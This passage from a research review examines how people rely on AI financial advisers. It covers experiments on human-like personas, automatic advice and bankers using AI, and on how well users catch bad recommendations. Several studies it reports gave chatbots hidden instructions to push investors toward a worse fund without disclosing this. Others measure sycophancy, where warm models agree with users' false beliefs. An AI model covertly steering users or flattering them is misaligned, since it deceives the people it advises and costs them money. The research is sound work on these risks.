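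Back and colleagues argue that Charles made players trade worse by discouraging them from asking for advice. Using mediation analysis, they estimate this indirect effect at 0.044, with a margin of error from 0.022 to 0.073. But players chose how often to ask, and being careful may have led some players both to ask more and to trade better.

The automatic versions are a fairer test because they gave everyone the advice. Players without Charles received almost twice as many recommendations automatically as on request, yet their disposition effect stayed at −0.11. A few recommendations may have been enough, since the advice followed one rule that players could work out. If so, asking less would mainly harm people who never asked. Players who never asked had a disposition effect of about 0.1 with either adviser, slightly worse than players in the first study who had no adviser.

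The two advisers also took different amounts of effort to use. Players with Charles had to type something, even if only "Help", while the others clicked a button. Back and colleagues doubt that effort explains the result, because the total number of messages to Charles, including small talk, did not differ significantly from the number of clicks. This makes effort a less likely explanation but does not rule it out, because someone may enjoy typing a greeting to see how the software responds and still find it tedious to type a request for advice every round. Testing an unnamed chat window that also required typing would show how much of the difference came from Charles's persona.

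### The psychological cost of asking

Back and colleagues favor the explanation that asking for help is psychologically unpleasant. It can make a person feel incompetent or dependent, and it means giving up some control over the decision. These feelings may be weaker when a person presses a button than when she has to ask a character with a face. In support, the researchers cite experiments in which human-like helpers in computer games made players feel less autonomous and enjoy the game less.

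They did not measure embarrassment or loss of control, so the explanation remains a plausible guess. They could rule out a difference in trust as an alternative explanation, because players found Charles more sociable than the button but did not rate the two significantly differently on competence, goodwill or honesty. A study that measured only trust would have found little difference between the advisers and missed the people who never asked for advice.

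This discomfort resembles the fear of judgement that can make people hide embarrassing debts, but the players only had to admit that they might need help choosing among six imaginary assets. People could find it harder to ask about their own pensions, especially if they think they should already understand them. Asking could also become easier with practice. Back and colleagues cite research on voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa in which human-like features had less influence on continued use once people had adopted the assistants.

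People who ask a chatbot for less help don't necessarily talk to it less. In Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' study, participants sent more messages to the most human-like chatbot, and players with Charles used about a third of their messages for other things, such as small talk or questions about their portfolio.

### Advice that arrives unasked

A firm can spare customers the effort of asking by offering advice automatically, and it can also carry out the advice. Lambrecht, Oechssler and Weidenholzer (2026), in *On the Benefits of Robo-Advice in Financial Markets*, compared these approaches over ten weeks. They did not vary how human-like the adviser was. British participants received £50 to invest in the experiment. One group traded alone, another received recommendations, and a third had a robo-adviser that carried out its recommendations unless the investor overruled it.

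By the last week, about 38% of participants trading alone held only cash, compared with 25% of those who received recommendations and 0.4% of those whose adviser acted by default. The default group also rebalanced and hedged better than those who only received advice. The researchers estimated that default investing was worth almost £7.50 more to a participant than trading alone, after accounting for their attitude to risk.

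These investors did worse because they had to act on the advice themselves, just as some of Back and colleagues' players did worse because they had to ask for it. But both experiments used good advice. Lambrecht and colleagues designed their robo-adviser to recommend the best portfolio, so investors did better the more closely they followed it. If a system made mistakes, automatic advice would expose people to them who would never have asked for advice, and with default investing, their money would be invested on the bad advice unless they noticed. Automatic advice spares users the feeling of having to ask for help, but they also lose a moment when they might stop to think about what they want.

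### A real banker behind the advice

A firm can also have a person prepare advice with AI. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) compared advice from AI alone with advice that a banker had prepared with AI at one of Germany's largest savings banks. The advice was about whether to invest in personal loans that might not be repaid. The researchers first trained an AI on more than a million past loans, and it correctly predicted repayment or default in 73% of test cases.

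Twenty-seven of the bank's advisers then assessed loans before and after seeing the AI's risk ratings. Each adviser had the final say, and after seeing the ratings they agreed with the AI's investment recommendation only 70% of the time. Their involvement didn't significantly change the accuracy of the advice.

In the autumn of 2021, the team recruited customers in two branches and analysed the decisions of 130. The researchers randomly assigned each customer to receive advice from an AI, a banker working with AI, or a banker who used AI but whose description didn't mention it. Customers had €100 available for each of ten real past loans and decided whether to invest in each one, once before receiving advice and again afterwards. At least a tenth of the customers would receive the proceeds of one of their decisions, chosen at random.

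On the four loans where the AI and the banker gave identical advice, customers' final decisions matched that advice 79.2% of the time when they knew a banker was involved and 68.3% of the time when it came from the AI alone. These figures include customers who had already made the recommended choice before the advice. Across all ten loans, after adjusting for first decisions and differences in the advice, the banker's involvement raised agreement by 15.5 percentage points. The increase was 21.3 points for riskier loans and 9.4 points for safer ones, but this difference could be due to chance.

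Customers who followed the advice more did better financially in this setting. Yang and colleagues estimate that the banker's involvement raised payoffs by about 45%. They calculated this from the logarithms of payoffs, which give a lot of weight to near-total losses, so the average customer did not necessarily end up with 45% more money. Three of the ten recommendations from each source were wrong. The main measure of reliance counts agreement with right and wrong recommendations alike, so it doesn't show whether the banker's name made customers worse at rejecting the wrong ones.

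A second experiment, conducted online in 2024, helps explain why the banker mattered. All 87 participants in the analysis received the same recommendations, and the researchers told everyone that the adviser was right about 70% of the time. Final decisions matched the advice 71% of the time with a banker and 65% with the AI alone, and the adjusted difference of 7.1 percentage points was statistically significant.

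Before learning which adviser they would have, participants guessed that a banker would be right less than 70% of the time and that AI would be right close to 70% of the time. Expected accuracy therefore does not explain why they followed the banker. The results suggest that affective trust mattered, particularly for people who were unsure of their own decisions, but accounting for it reduced the banker's effect only from 7.1 to 5.9 points. Answers to the questions about cognitive trust were inconsistent, so the experiment could easily have missed a role for perceived competence.

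### Why a real person is a different treatment

A banker can change the AI's advice, notice a problem it missed, or answer to a customer who complains. Customers may therefore have a reason to give more weight to advice that a banker has checked, although in the savings-bank experiment the banker did not make the advice more accurate. A photo and a first name give a chatbot none of these abilities, and customers learn nothing about the quality of its advice from seeing them.

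The risk is that a human-like interface may work through the same feelings as a real banker's involvement. The savings bank's customers did not discuss the loans with the banker who had assessed them, but learned from a description that a banker was involved. If that was enough to reassure them, a human-like interface might provide some of the same reassurance with no banker behind it. The experiment did not test such an interface, so its 15.5-point result does not estimate the effect of adding a name or a face.

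People also don't always follow advice more when it comes from a human. In Christoph Merkle's *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice*, people followed ChatGPT more often than a financial professional, though the two may not have given equally good advice. Their preference for the AI's advice weakened when they could see how their investments were doing partway through. Merkle concludes that these short-term results, which depend partly on luck, distracted people from the quality of the recommendations.

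The way advice is written can matter separately from its source. Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *Trustworthy FinAInce*, tested this with 285 American adults and eight financial decisions. They wrote each recommendation in three styles, those of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner and an online community, and kept the facts and reasoning the same. Some participants saw a label naming the matching source, others saw a false label, and others saw none.

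Style affected more of people's judgements about the advice, including how safe it seemed, than labels did. Labelling the advice as an expert's mainly made the source seem more knowledgeable. In a separate ranking without labels, people still liked the planner's style best. The study measured intended rather than actual reliance, because people rated advice for an imaginary person and did not have to act on it. But an LLM can write like a certified planner without being certified, and people may give it some of the confidence they would give a planner because of its style alone.

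### Too little reliance and too much

The experiment by Back and colleagues provides the best evidence that human-like design can cause underreliance. Their adviser's recommendations were correct given the information available, but people had to ask for them, and fewer did so when the adviser was Charles, the human-like version. Hodge and colleagues found that people relied less on a named robo-adviser when the task seemed complex, but this was a mistake only if its advice was worth following.

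Overreliance has appeared when the adviser takes the lead without waiting to be asked. Hildebrand and Bergner's chat offered unsuitable portfolios unprompted, and people accepted them more often than when a form presented them. The two studies are only loosely comparable because their tasks and study designs differed, but they suggest that designers should consider who starts the exchange as well as how human the adviser seems.

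A design's overall effect depends on how many people ask for advice and how many of them follow it. In the second trading study, 87.5% of players asked the plain adviser for at least one recommendation, and 70.5% asked Charles, the human-like one. If 60% of those who ask a plain adviser follow its advice, 52.5% of all users act on it (0.875 × 60%). A human-like adviser that only 70.5% of people consult would have to persuade about 74% of those people to match that. A firm with good advice could therefore make its adviser more persuasive and still help fewer customers, though people who are too shy to ask are better off when the advice is bad.

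With an LLM adviser, both problems could arise in the same conversation. The user usually has to start the conversation, and some people may put it off because they don't want to look ignorant. Once they start, the model can make suggestions they didn't ask for, such as moving $500 a month into savings. If a bank measures only how many chatbot users follow the advice, it will miss the customers who never opened the chat.

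## How well people notice bad advice from a chatbot

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, tested how well users judge a chatbot's recommendation. Users chose between two funds, one of which left the investor with more money whatever the market did.

### Two funds and two fees

The experiment took place online in April and May 2026. Of its 3,700 participants, 2,300 played investors, and the rest played human advisers or banks. Each investor received 100 units of experimental money in each of six periods and decided how much to put into an index fund every period, from 15 units to all 100. The rest went into a savings account that paid no interest. The index had a 70% chance of rising by 30% each period and a 30% chance of falling by 10%. Only after fixing the amount did investors see the two funds, which tracked the same index and charged different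 fees:

| | Commission on each contribution | Fee on the final value |
|---|---|---|
| Fund A | 2 units | 9% |
| Fund B | 6 units | 3% |

Suppose an investor contributes 45 units a period. Fund A deducts 2 units from each contribution, invests the other 43 and takes 9% of their final value, so the investor receives 43 × 0.91 = 39.13 units multiplied by the growth of the index. Fund B invests 39 units and takes 3% at the end, so the investor receives 39 × 0.97 = 37.83 units multiplied by the same growth. Fund A therefore pays the investor about 3.4% more however the index performs.

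For someone who contributes 100 units, B is better, with 94 × 0.97 = 91.18 against 98 × 0.91 = 89.18 for A. The funds are equal for a contribution x at which

(x − 2) × 0.91 = (x − 6) × 0.97, which gives x ≈ 66.7

Anyone contributing 66 units or less should choose A, and anyone contributing 67 or more should choose B, however cautious or adventurous they are.

### What investors did with good and bad advice

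Of the 300 investors who chose without advice, 63.7% picked the better fund. Another 600 had to send at least one message to a chatbot running on GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model. For each of these 600, the researchers picked one of the funds at random and told the chatbot to steer the investor towards it without revealing the instruction. About half therefore got good advice and the rest got bad advice.

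When the chatbot gave good advice, 87.2% of participants chose the better fund, compared with 34.4% when it gave bad advice. The other 65.6% of those given bad advice followed it and chose the worse fund. The table compares this chatbot with three other advisers in the same experiment.

| Adviser | Followed good advice | Followed bad advice | Advice discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 65.6% | 21.6 points |
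| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 64.8% | 25.2 points |
| Human without financial training | 80.1% | 51.2% | 28.9 points |
| Professional financial adviser | 82.2% | 61.6% | 20.6 points |

Investors who talked to the chatbot agreed with its good advice 21.6 percentage points more often than with its bad advice. If they had ignored the chatbot and chosen as well as investors without advice, they would have agreed with good advice 63.7% of the time and with bad advice 36.3% of the time, a larger gap of 27.4 points. The difference between the two gaps could be due to chance, but there is no sign that investors who talked to the chatbot judged the funds better than investors who had no help.

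If such a chatbot recommended the better fund 55% of the time, about 63% of its users would choose that fund (0.55 × 87.2% + 0.45 × 34.4%), roughly the same share as among people without advice. When the researchers asked the same model which fund was better, without telling it to promote either, it was right for 99% of 1,000 contributions. With that advice, almost 87% of investors would choose the better fund. It would be sensible for a novice to follow such advice, and nobody told the investors in this study that half of the recommendations were bad.

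The stakes were also tiny. At 400 units to the pound, choosing the wrong fund cost someone contributing 45 units a period less than 4 pence on average, and the average loss was no more than about 9 pence at any contribution level. Some investors may have decided that this wasn't worth a calculation. On a £100,000 pension pot, the same percentage gap would be worth more than £3,000, and people might check more carefully.

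Greubel and colleagues' investors also had to follow the advice completely or reject it, because they were choosing between two funds. By contrast, the Korean pension savers studied by Choi and colleagues typically made about half of the adjustment that an AI suggested.

### A notice about the bank's interest

The researchers showed another 600 investors the same chatbot, presented as their bank's. They added a conflict-of-interest notice that another participant, representing the bank, would receive a bonus depending on which fund the investor chose. The bonus was real and worth £2.50.

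Greubel and colleagues expected the notice to make investors more sceptical, but it had no detectable effect. Investors followed bad advice from the bank's chatbot 64.8% of the time and from the neutral chatbot 65.6% of the time. The margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way, so the notice may have had a modest benefit that the experiment could not detect.

The notice also left out which fund the bank was being paid to promote, the information investors most needed. Without it, an investor who distrusts the chatbot still has to compare the fees. She can't just do the opposite of what it recommends, because the bank might gain from the better fund. Hildebrand and Bergner's notice had no clear effect on chat users either.

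### The chatbot against paid human advisers

Another 600 investors each chatted by text with a human adviser, a fellow participant who earned a £2.50 bonus if the investor chose the fund assigned to that adviser. These investors also knew that their choice would affect the adviser's bonus, so the bank's chatbot is the fairest comparison. When the human advisers promoted the worse fund, 48.8% of investors chose the better one, compared with 35.2% when the bank's chatbot promoted the worse fund. The chatbot was also more persuasive than the human advisers when it promoted the better fund.

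People who reported working as financial advisers did better than the other humans. When they promoted the worse fund, 38.4% of investors still chose the better one, close to the 34.8% for the two chatbots combined. The difference could be due to chance, since only 200 investors had a professional adviser.

An adviser therefore doesn't have to be human, or pass for human, to lead people into a bad choice. These investors knew they were talking to software, and it influenced them more than untrained people with money at stake did. But the study did not vary human-like cues. The researchers instructed the chatbot to write in a "simple, friendly, and natural way" for everyone, so it already sounded somewhat like a person. Adding a name or a face might have increased or reduced its influence.

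The reason the chatbot was more persuasive is less clear. Most conversations were short, and investors most often sent just one message. Humans and chatbots gave clear recommendations about equally often, and both based their arguments mostly on fees. The researchers had GPT-5 mini rate how persuasive the adviser was in each conversation, from 1 to 9. The chatbots averaged 6.22 and the humans 4.73. Each additional point on this scale was associated with a 6.6-percentage-point higher chance that the investor chose the promoted fund.

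Those ratings came from the same model that had given the advice, not from the investors. The researchers got similar results with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, but both models may give higher ratings to prose typical of language models. The investors' own answers were consistent with those ratings. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the influence of the advice at 3.39 for each chatbot and 2.83 for the untrained humans.

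### Investors who would have chosen well alone

Investors who contributed a little differed greatly from those who contributed a lot, but the averages don't show this. The table shows how many chose the better fund.

| Contribution per period | No advice | Neutral chatbot, good advice | Neutral chatbot, bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 units or less (fund A is better) | 28.1% | 74.4% | 15.8% |
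| 67 units or more (fund B is better) | 87.7% | 95.0% | 48.4% |

The University of Bayreuth, the researchers' university, interprets the second row as evidence that AI can talk financially capable people out of good decisions, in its press release *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026). The larger investors did score somewhat higher on a test of financial literacy. But without advice, 88% of them chose fund B, and so did 72% of the smaller investors, for whom it was the wrong choice. Most people seem to have picked the lower percentage fee regardless of how much they were contributing, an explanation that Greubel and colleagues also consider.

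Many of the larger investors may therefore have been right by luck. Someone who chose fund B by a rule of thumb has no calculation to check against when a chatbot gives a plausible reason for choosing A. Knowledge did help a little. Among investors who received bad advice from either chatbot, the chance of choosing the better fund was about 5 percentage points higher for each additional correct answer on the four-question literacy test.

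### Scepticism, verification and reliance

The experiment recorded investors' choices but not their reasons. Those who followed the bad advice may never have doubted it, may have doubted it but not known how to compare the fees, or may have worked out the answer and not cared about 4 pence. Investors who got bad advice from the neutral chatbot were slightly less satisfied with it than those who got good advice (3.75 against 4.08 out of 5), so some may have sensed that something was wrong and followed the advice anyway.

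Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, separate these possibilities. Their review concerns AI advisers that people use through an organisation they deal with, such as a bank's chatbot, and distinguishes reliance from two steps that may come before it:

- Scepticism is recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking.
- Verification is checking the answer against another source, which a user can attempt without finding the error.

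Users may doubt an answer without verifying it, or reject it without finding out what is wrong with it. All 18 studies in the review examine reliance, but only six examine verification and two examine scepticism. None is about financial advice, and hardly any research has observed an organisation's real customers. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that nobody yet knows whether an official chatbot makes people less careful than an ordinary web search would.

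One of the 18 studies came closer to observing how people get from doubt to a decision. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, planted plausible false information in a model's answers while 77 people solved a quiz, summarised an article or planned a trip. Participants had a search engine on the same screen, and software logged what they did. According to Blanchard and colleagues, those who relied most on the false information often pasted in whole paragraphs and began without making sure they understood the task. Some hesitated over a false statement but then accepted it.

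People can also fail to benefit from good advice. The review describes a medical experiment by Bean and colleagues in which language models working alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Members of the public who used the models identified one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people using their usual sources. In the fund experiment, the chatbot already had the investor's contribution and both sets of fees. A real customer would have to supply these details, so a model's test accuracy may overstate how well its users choose.

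### Wrong answers to simple puzzles

The fund experiment might be exceptional because the chatbot was meant to steer people. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested a chatbot that simply gave confident wrong answers. Their three experiments, with a total of 1,372 people, used puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

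Participants could consult GPT-4o on each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation. In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to it solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, although they opened the chat on only about half the puzzles.

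The table shows how often people who opened the chat followed the chatbot's answer. In the third experiment, some participants could earn 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and they learned after every puzzle whether they had got it right.

| | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Advice discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% | 12.9 points |
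| Experiment 3, no payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 points |
| Experiment 3, payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 points |

The 80% figure somewhat overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were ones people often reach on their own. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence that it misled people. People with the chatbot were also more confident, averaging 77% compared with 65% for those without it, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

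Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of using it to aid their own reasoning. The third experiment suggests that many people could have caught more errors than they did. Payment and feedback raised the share of wrong answers that people rejected from 20.0% to 42.3%, and slightly raised the share of right answers that they followed.

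Because the same people received both payment and feedback, the experiment can't show which mattered more. This limits what we can conclude about finance, where the stakes are high but feedback is poor. Someone solving puzzles who learns at once that the chatbot was wrong can be more careful with its next answer, but a saver who picks the more expensive of two index funds sees only that her balance has grown and may never find out what the other fund would have paid.

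### Who checks, and whether it helps

Greubel and colleagues did not record whether investors looked anything up, and Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to use other help. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, let 199 people use any source they liked and tracked the web pages they opened. Participants answered six factual multiple-choice questions alongside a chatbot that had answered half of them correctly. Each question had a button that opened a Google search.

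Participants varied widely in how often they checked sources other than AI, with 82 doing so for all six questions and 63 for none. Those who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to check. There was no detectable difference between how often people checked wrong answers and correct ones. They turned to other websites more often when they thought a question was hard for a chatbot, but this belief also led them to reject correct answers.

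Opening more websites did not make people more accurate, partly because the researchers had chosen the most common misleading search results as the chatbot's wrong answers. One question was which investment firm had committed $5 billion to a fund focused on India in 2025. No firm had, but the chatbot answered BlackRock, and a search turned up similar investments that could seem to confirm it. Product comparisons can pose the same problem when many websites repeat a provider's claims.

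Participants who felt familiar with a topic were more likely to accept a wrong answer about it. Those who rated their knowledge of AI and chatbots highly were better at avoiding wrong answers, although they did not check answers more often. Yazan and colleagues suggest that this group was better at evaluating what they found. The participants may have been unusual, because most people who started the study dropped out when they learned they had to install tracking software.

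### What a novice needs in order to check

To catch a bad recommendation by checking it, a user has to suspect it, know what to compare, find a source independent of the adviser, and take the time to use it. Suppose 60% of users doubt a bad recommendation, half of those know what to compare, and two-thirds of those have a good source and use it. Only 20% of users then catch the error, so improving one step may achieve little if the others remain weak.

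Novices find it hard to suspect a wrong answer because it can be as fluent as a right one. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), which is based on users' own accounts, some said they check an answer when it seems strange to them or when a mistake would have serious consequences. But a recommendation to choose the fund with the lower commission seems strange only to people who already have some idea of how the two fees combine, and who therefore need the advice least.

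People become warier when they see errors for themselves. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 Americans ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. One, three or five of the attempts failed. Participants could then bid for the chance to use the tool and earn 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

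If the tool had worked as well for participants as in the demonstration, a chance to use it would have been worth 45 cents on average after one failure and 25 cents after five. Bids fell by 6 cents, while the value fell by 20 cents. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, which may be why even those who had seen it fail only once bid so little. Still, seeing an error affected their behaviour, whereas the fund investors had no failures to learn from.

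Knowledge matters even when all the figures are available. The experiment gave the fund investors both fees, and they had chosen the contribution themselves. They still had to work out that the commission comes off each contribution and the percentage fee comes off the final value, and then do two multiplications.

An independent source is one that is unlikely to repeat the adviser's mistake. The same chatbot doesn't qualify. Asking it whether it was sure would have been useless in the fund experiment, because it had been instructed never to deviate from the assigned fund. Another AI may be better. In the study by Yazan and colleagues, people who consulted other AI tools more were more accurate overall. However, they were no more accurate on the questions for which they consulted those tools more than usual, so the advantage may have come from differences between the people rather than from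 the tools.

A link makes a source easier to reach, but users may not open it. The chatbot in that study gave links with its answers, but the linked pages made up only about 1% of the non-AI pages that participants visited. For a fund, the most useful source is usually the provider's official fee document, which a novice may not know exists.

People are also worse at catching errors when they have little time to check. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, some participants had 30 seconds for each puzzle. Among those who consulted the chatbot at least twice, the share of puzzles solved despite a wrong answer from the chatbot was 20.4% without a time limit and 12.1% with one. Savers rarely face a 30-second limit, but they may be using a banking app on the way to work, and saving time is one of the main reasons to use a chatbot for advice.

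## Do friendly personas make advice worse and errors harder to notice?

A firm can give its AI adviser a persona, meaning a consistent character that might be cheerful or cautious. A friendly persona could make the advice worse if a model that writes like a supportive friend avoids telling a worried saver that her plan won't work. It could also make her read the advice less critically, because it seems to come from somebody kind. Researchers can test whether the advice gets worse without involving users, by asking a model questions with known answers. To test whether people read less critically, they have to give people the same advice, some of it wrong, under different personas. So far they have done much more of the first kind of test.

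### Training models to be warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and four open models of different sizes to sound warmer. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Here the examples came from 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT, with the replies rewritten by GPT-4o. Its instructions, which appear in an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), were to write "as if spoken by someone's closest and most supportive friend" and keep every fact unchanged.

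The original models and their warm copies then answered the same questions from four tests. The originals' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, and the warm copies made more mistakes on every test.

| Test | Rise in errors after warmth training |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 points |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 points |
| Conspiracy theories and other disinformation | 5.4 points |
| General knowledge | 4.9 points |

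The average rise was 7.4 percentage points, well below the 10 to 30 points in the paper's abstract. Some of the errors were evasions. The Oxford Internet Institute (2026), on its page about the study, gives the example of a user who asks whether coughing can prevent a heart attack. Most models label this a hoax, but a warm one described coughing as "an interesting response".

The researchers also added a personal remark to each question. The gap between the warm models and the originals widened to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and narrowed to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model. Anger, happiness and closeness made no clear difference.

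Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, such as by agreeing with a false belief. The researchers tested for it by adding a wrong answer to the question, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." All the models made more mistakes when the user suggested a wrong answer, but the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. The gap was 12.1 points when the user also expressed an emotion. Conversations about money often contain both, as when an investor writes that he is miserable about his losses and thinks he should sell everything.

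None of the four tests was about finance, and questions with a single right answer are only part of an adviser's work. Ibrahim and colleagues did find early signs that warm models also agree too readily with users who ask for personal advice. They note that commercial developers may use more sophisticated training methods, and that users may rarely combine a factual question with an emotional disclosure in the same message.

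### Was warmth the cause?

Further training on any examples can make a model worse, because it can disturb what the model learned before. To check for this, Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style, direct and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the originals' to 13 points below. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge and arithmetic, except for the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on broad knowledge. The warm models wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced their average rise in errors only from 7.4 points to 7.0.

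Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that this evidence is incomplete without models trained on the same conversations in their original tone, because cold rewriting also changes the style and might improve accuracy. They fine-tuned three small models of about 8 billion parameters on 15,870 conversations from the same collection, training one copy of each on ChatGPT's original replies and another on warm rewrites. The table shows how far accuracy fell, averaged over the three tests that both teams scored for correct answers (medical knowledge, common misconceptions and general knowledge).

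| Model | Trained on original replies | Trained on warm replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 4.3 points | 6.0 points |
| Qwen3 | 5.7 points | 6.3 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9.0 points | 5.3 points |

Both kinds of training caused similar losses, averaging 6.3 points for the original replies and 5.9 for the warm ones. If Ibrahim and colleagues had tested only warm copies of small models, they could have blamed warmth for a loss that any training on these conversations would cause.

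The two results may still be compatible. The three models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained to be cold held up well, and all were much larger than 8 billion parameters. Shi and colleagues used small models and about ten times as many conversations, so their models had more opportunity to forget. The best way to settle the matter would be to train a large model on the original replies, which neither team did.

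Some other results from Shi and colleagues count against warmth. They built a second training set that was closer to the tests. Training on a version that was warm throughout lowered all three models' honesty scores by 9 to 23 points. These scores measured whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. In another version, the tone depended on the subject, for example direct for mathematics and warm for emotional distress. Models trained on that version did better on honesty, with changes ranging from a loss of 8 points to a gain of 20. Warmth throughout was therefore worse than warmth on selected subjects, but the second training set had no neutral version to show whether it was also worse than no warmth.

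Many firms will instruct an existing model to be friendly instead of training one. Ibrahim and colleagues found that such instructions had smaller and less consistent effects than training. Shi and colleagues found that telling GPT-4o mini to be warm in every reply cut its score on general knowledge from 73% to 62%. Telling it to be warm about feelings and direct about facts avoided the loss.

### Sycophancy in the models of 2026

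All of these models are old or small by current standards. The closest evidence on newer ones comes from *FIGS*, in which Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. They had another language model play a user who pressed for a particular conclusion over five messages, and a third model judged whether the replies gave way. They did not train the tested models to be warm. Sympathy, such as acknowledging a user's fear, did not count as sycophancy if the model kept to the facts.

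With ordinary instructions, the models failed in 26% to 64% of the conversations. Those rates probably exaggerate the problem in everyday use, because the researchers wrote two candidates for every scenario and preferred the one that had already made another model fail. Nearly all failures (94%) came after the first reply, so a bank that tested its adviser only on single questions would miss most of them. Finance shared a category with health and law, so it has no separate figure.

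The researchers then tried two other sets of instructions. In one, they told the model to put accuracy first and use a neutral tone. In the other, they kept the rules about holding a position under pressure but asked for proportionate warmth and attention to the user's feelings.

| Share of conversations with sycophancy | Ordinary instructions | Warm but firm | Neutral, accuracy first |
|---|---|---|---|
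| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4% | 24.9% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.4% | 8.2% | 3.1% |

A warm model can therefore be much less sycophantic than the same model with ordinary instructions. But warmth may still increase sycophancy. Across the four models that received all three sets of instructions, the warm version was 5 to 18 points more sycophantic than the neutral one, although both had similar rules about standing firm. The instructions also differed in other ways, so tone may not account for the whole gap. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote the warm version with their own scoring rules in mind, so it might do less well elsewhere.

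The neutral instructions also made models less likely to acknowledge what users had told them. In a separate set of conversations that tested this, Gemini's failure rate rose from 5.5% to 41.8% and GPT-6 Astra's from 0.9% to 15.5%. A borrower may stop using an adviser that ignores her distress before she acts on its advice, even if it is accurate about her debts.

### An extroverted financial adviser

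*Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) tested AI financial advisers with different personas. The analysis covered 31 people from a university, who each used an extroverted adviser and a conscientious one in random order. Both advisers ran on Llama 3.1 8B, one of the small models that Shi and colleagues later used.

Each participant played an investor from a short story, such as a cautious person who wanted regular dividends from established companies. In the elicitation stage, the adviser asked questions to find out the investor's three main preferences. In the advice stage, the participant discussed four stocks with the adviser, one at a time, and then ranked them by how much they wanted to invest in each. A financial expert had already ranked the stocks according to the same three preferences. The researchers measured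 how well the two rankings matched, using a rank correlation. For four stocks without ties, it is

match = 1 − (sum of squared differences in rank) / 10

A participant who agreed with the expert except for swapping the top two stocks would score 1 − (1 + 1) / 10 = 0.8. Identical rankings score 1, opposite rankings score −1, and random ones average 0.

| | Extroverted | Conscientious |
|---|---|---|
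| Preferences the adviser captured | 70% | 73% |
| Match with the expert's ranking | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Match when the adviser captured most preferences | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Match when it did not | −0.29 | −0.03 |
| Willingness to use the adviser (out of 7) | 5.46 | 4.89 |
| Trust in its competence (out of 7) | 6.08 | 5.96 |
| Emotional trust (out of 7) | 5.15 | 5.04 |

Participants made worse choices with the extroverted adviser but were more willing to use it. It used more positive words and fewer negative or uncertain ones than the other adviser. It also tended to skip over serious drawbacks of a stock, so the persona changed the content of the advice as well as its tone.

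The evidence that it led to worse decisions is weak. The researchers report no statistical test of the difference between 0.12 and 0.26, and a ranking of only four stocks is a very noisy measure. If people ranked the stocks at random, their scores would have a standard deviation of 0.58. With that much variation and 31 people, the standard error of the difference between the averages would be about 0.15, slightly more than the difference itself. A gap this large would appear by chance about a third of the time, and the researchers would need roughly 275 people to detect it reliably.

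The difference in willingness to use the adviser is more solid (p = .005) and remains significant after correcting for the survey's seven questions. Takayanagi and colleagues' conclusion that participants also trusted the extroverted adviser more is doubtful. Neither kind of trust differed significantly in the full group. Emotional trust differed only among participants whose preferences both advisers had captured (p = .034), and that difference would not remain significant after the same correction.

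Even a larger study with the same design could not show that friendliness made the advice worse, because the instructions for the extroverted adviser specified low conscientiousness as well as high extroversion, agreeableness and openness. A model told to be careless may give careless advice whether or not it is friendly. A better test would change only the friendliness.

A companion experiment with 29 other people gives some idea of how well users notice advice quality. One adviser received the preferences from the elicitation stage and the other did not. Rankings matched the expert's better with the adviser that had the preferences (0.31 against 0.11), and clearly better when the elicitation had gone well (0.48). Yet participants rated the two advisers about the same on trust, usefulness and even understanding of their needs. The only clear difference in ratings was that they thought the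 informed adviser provided more of the financial knowledge they needed.

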